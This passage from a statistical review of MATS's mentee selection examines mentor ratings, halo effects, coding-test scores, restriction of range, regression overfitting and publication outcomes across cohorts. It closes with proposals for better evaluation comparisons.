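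One participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered being very impressed by a few people in 2023 and less so in 2025, but they also remembered more very incompetent people in 2023. This is one person's impression, and people may be harder to impress the second time. The ratings don't contradict it, since they suggest that later cohorts had fewer weak scholars. The 25th-percentile rating rose from each cohort to the next in the table, though only by 0.37 in total.

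If a few exceptional people produce most of a program's impact, a cohort with fewer weak scholars and fewer outstanding ones could achieve less than another cohort with the same average rating. A 10-point scale would hardly show the difference between outstanding scholars and good ones. One MATS mentor wrote that they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless the scholar had very obviously earned it.

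### Four grades or one?

MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one general factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variance in the four grades, depending on the cohort, compared with 25% if the grades were unrelated. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of grades, so a scholar with a high grade for research execution usually has a high grade for commitment too.

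The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every grade. Psychologists have known about halo effects in ratings for over a century. But good researchers may also be good at several things, and one mentor's grades aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the grades contain less detail than they appear to. A scholar with an 8 for execution and a 7 for knowledge may not be noticeably better at execution.

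However, they aren't quite a single grade, because a second factor accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variance. The analysis gives a lower figure in its conclusions, 10% to 15%.

### Coding scores and later ratings

Coding scores are the clearest case of a signal that predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Three cohorts took the same CodeSignal test, and MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and then with mentors' ratings:

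| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with later rating | Scholars with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The average correlation, weighted by number of scholars, is −0.09, with a margin of about ±0.14. *C1* considers this result robust and treats it as significant evidence against using the test in selection.

Restriction of range could explain most of this. Suppose mentors admit the 10% of applicants who impress them most overall, and their impressions correlate at 0.5 with how well people would do. Suppose also that coding scores correlate at 0.5 with those impressions, and predict performance only through them. Across all applicants, the correlation between coding scores and performance is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is quite useful for a single test. If everything is normally distributed, the correlation among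 those admitted is only about 0.05, while the AUC for admission is about 0.77. A useful coding test could therefore produce nearly the same pattern as MATS's data. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take more than 3,000 scholars, and MATS had 198.

The actual average is slightly lower than 0.05. This may be chance, or mentors may have given coding scores too much weight. If they did, people who got in because of a high score would do a little worse than the rest, and the correlation would fall below zero.

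The separate grades suggest that mentors did trade coding off against other qualities. *C1* calls the correlations between coding scores and these grades small and inconsistent, but the correlation with commitment to the mission was negative in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Mentors probably accepted some strong programmers who cared less about AI safety, and some weaker programmers who cared a lot. The correlations with research execution, where programming should help most, were also negative (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04).

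These results show that among the people mentors accept, a higher coding score is no reason to expect a higher rating. They don't show that programming is useless to scholars. They are a good argument against using the test to choose between two otherwise strong applicants, but a much weaker one against using it to screen out people who can hardly program. They also apply only to the old test, since MATS switched to a different one in summer 2026.

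### Mentors' regrets and suggestions

The mentor who turned down two top scorers on the coding test in winter 2023–24 later wished for more programming experience. Rocket and colleagues write that this wish was about the mentor's applicants, not the scholars the mentor chose, so the mentor didn't necessarily regret the choice. The mentor may have wanted someone who could both program and do good research, and found nobody who could. The test measured general programming ability, so even a perfect score didn't guarantee experience with machine learning code.

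MATS also had only enough tests that winter for 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read the applications first and decide whom to test. One mentor spent time working out which applicants should have coding interviews, then heard that MATS wanted to hold them only where really necessary, and none took place. MATS responded by getting enough tests for the next program to screen everyone who applied to mentors needing engineers.

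When MATS asked mentors how to improve selection, one chose "more qualified candidates to choose from", but said that this always seems better and that the scholars were already impressive. Another wished their scholars were better at everything, but suspected that such people wouldn't want to be their scholars. This mentor also thought one or two of their scholars were hidden talents, held back by weaknesses such as poor communication. A stricter mentor might have rejected them for those weaknesses.

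After its experience the previous summer, MATS had asked for better information for applicants as well as mentors. It added a section on personal fit to mentors' descriptions so that applicants who wanted close supervision could avoid mentors who didn't offer it. Some bad matches result from applicants' choices, and mentors can't prevent all of these by reading applications more carefully.

### How much do applications reveal?

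MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education and the skills on people's résumés to predict mentors' ratings. For cohorts 8 and 9, it adds the central reviewers' four scores. These explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9.

Two of the three figures exceed the "at most ~25%" that *MATS fellow selection* gives as its summary, but the true shares are probably lower than all three, because any regression fits its own data partly by chance. The models apparently had five inputs for cohort 7 and nine for the others, with 55 to 67 scholars per cohort. Even inputs unrelated to the ratings would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. The standard correction for this reduces the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%, so "at most 25%" is a reasonable summary. The sample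 sizes are somewhat uncertain, because MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists only 37 and 58 scholars for the first two cohorts.

*C2* may well be right that selecting people from applications is fundamentally hard, but low figures for admitted scholars don't prove it. In the earlier example, mentors' impressions explained 25% of the variance in performance among all applicants but only about 5% among those admitted. *C2* also suggests that a rubric can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but its data can't test this because mentors had already rejected most of those people.

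References gave little extra information. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that the 32 scholars in cohort 9 with a reference from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, and the references did not improve the predictions once the analysis included the central reviewers' scores.

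### Measures that don't depend on the mentor

Scholars also write a research plan during the program, which other people grade. In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that in later cohorts, the plans' scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23 in cohort 7, 0.11 in cohort 8 and 0.06 in cohort 9) and almost not at all with publications.

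*D6* concludes that mentors' ratings are the better measure, but low agreement between the two measures doesn't show which is wrong. The plans are a poor test of research ability in any case. In 2023, some scholars neglected them because they weren't applying for the extension or already had funding, and some mentors told their scholars to prioritize research.

Publications are a more independent measure, although mentors often help choose the project and write the paper. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 43 of the 56 scholars they evaluated (77%) could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists 51 alumni whose last cohort was that one or, apparently, its extension. By May 2026, 33 of them (65%) had at least one recorded publication of any kind. The mentors were probably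 too optimistic, although some alumni may have chosen other work and the records may be incomplete.

The same analysis uses applications to predict who publishes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. The models were tested on the same people they were fitted to, and one cohort had only 21 people. A model with several inputs could do that well on such a small group by chance. Cohort 9 also had only about six months to publish.

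### Comparisons that would tell us more

There don't seem to be any published results yet on how the centrally screened scholars of summer 2026 performed. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* offers a partial substitute. A language model sorted the skills of scholars from cohorts 8 and 9 into three levels, as in the 2026 process, and the analysis counted the skills at each level. The counts explained about 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings, while human central reviewers' scores explained about 17%. The author calls the comparison unfair because it leaves out the full rubric grades that MATS used in 2026. Grading the old applications with the full rubric would be an easy improvement.

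The megastream could provide fairer ratings with almost no extra work. Its scholars get a primary mentor only after they arrive, so the person who rates them often won't be the person who most wanted to admit them. MATS could check whether their admission scores predict those ratings. Research managers, who see scholars every week, could also rate them, although scholars might then share fewer of their problems with the managers.

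For the other streams, MATS could remove the names from scholars' final reports and have two outside researchers grade each one. Comparing scholars of the same mentor would be most useful, since a report also reflects the mentor's ideas and help. If mentors' first choices did no better than their second or third, their rankings would add little. Many streams take only one scholar, so the comparison would need several cohorts.

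MATS could also test mentors' judgment by comparing two groups of rejected applicants, since a comparison with scholars would also reflect the benefits of the program. In summer 2026, streams ranked 63 people who didn't get an offer, and tested or interviewed about 330 others whom they didn't rank. If mentors can recognize good researchers, the ranked group should publish more over the next two years, excluding anyone who later got a place. The groups are large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who publish.
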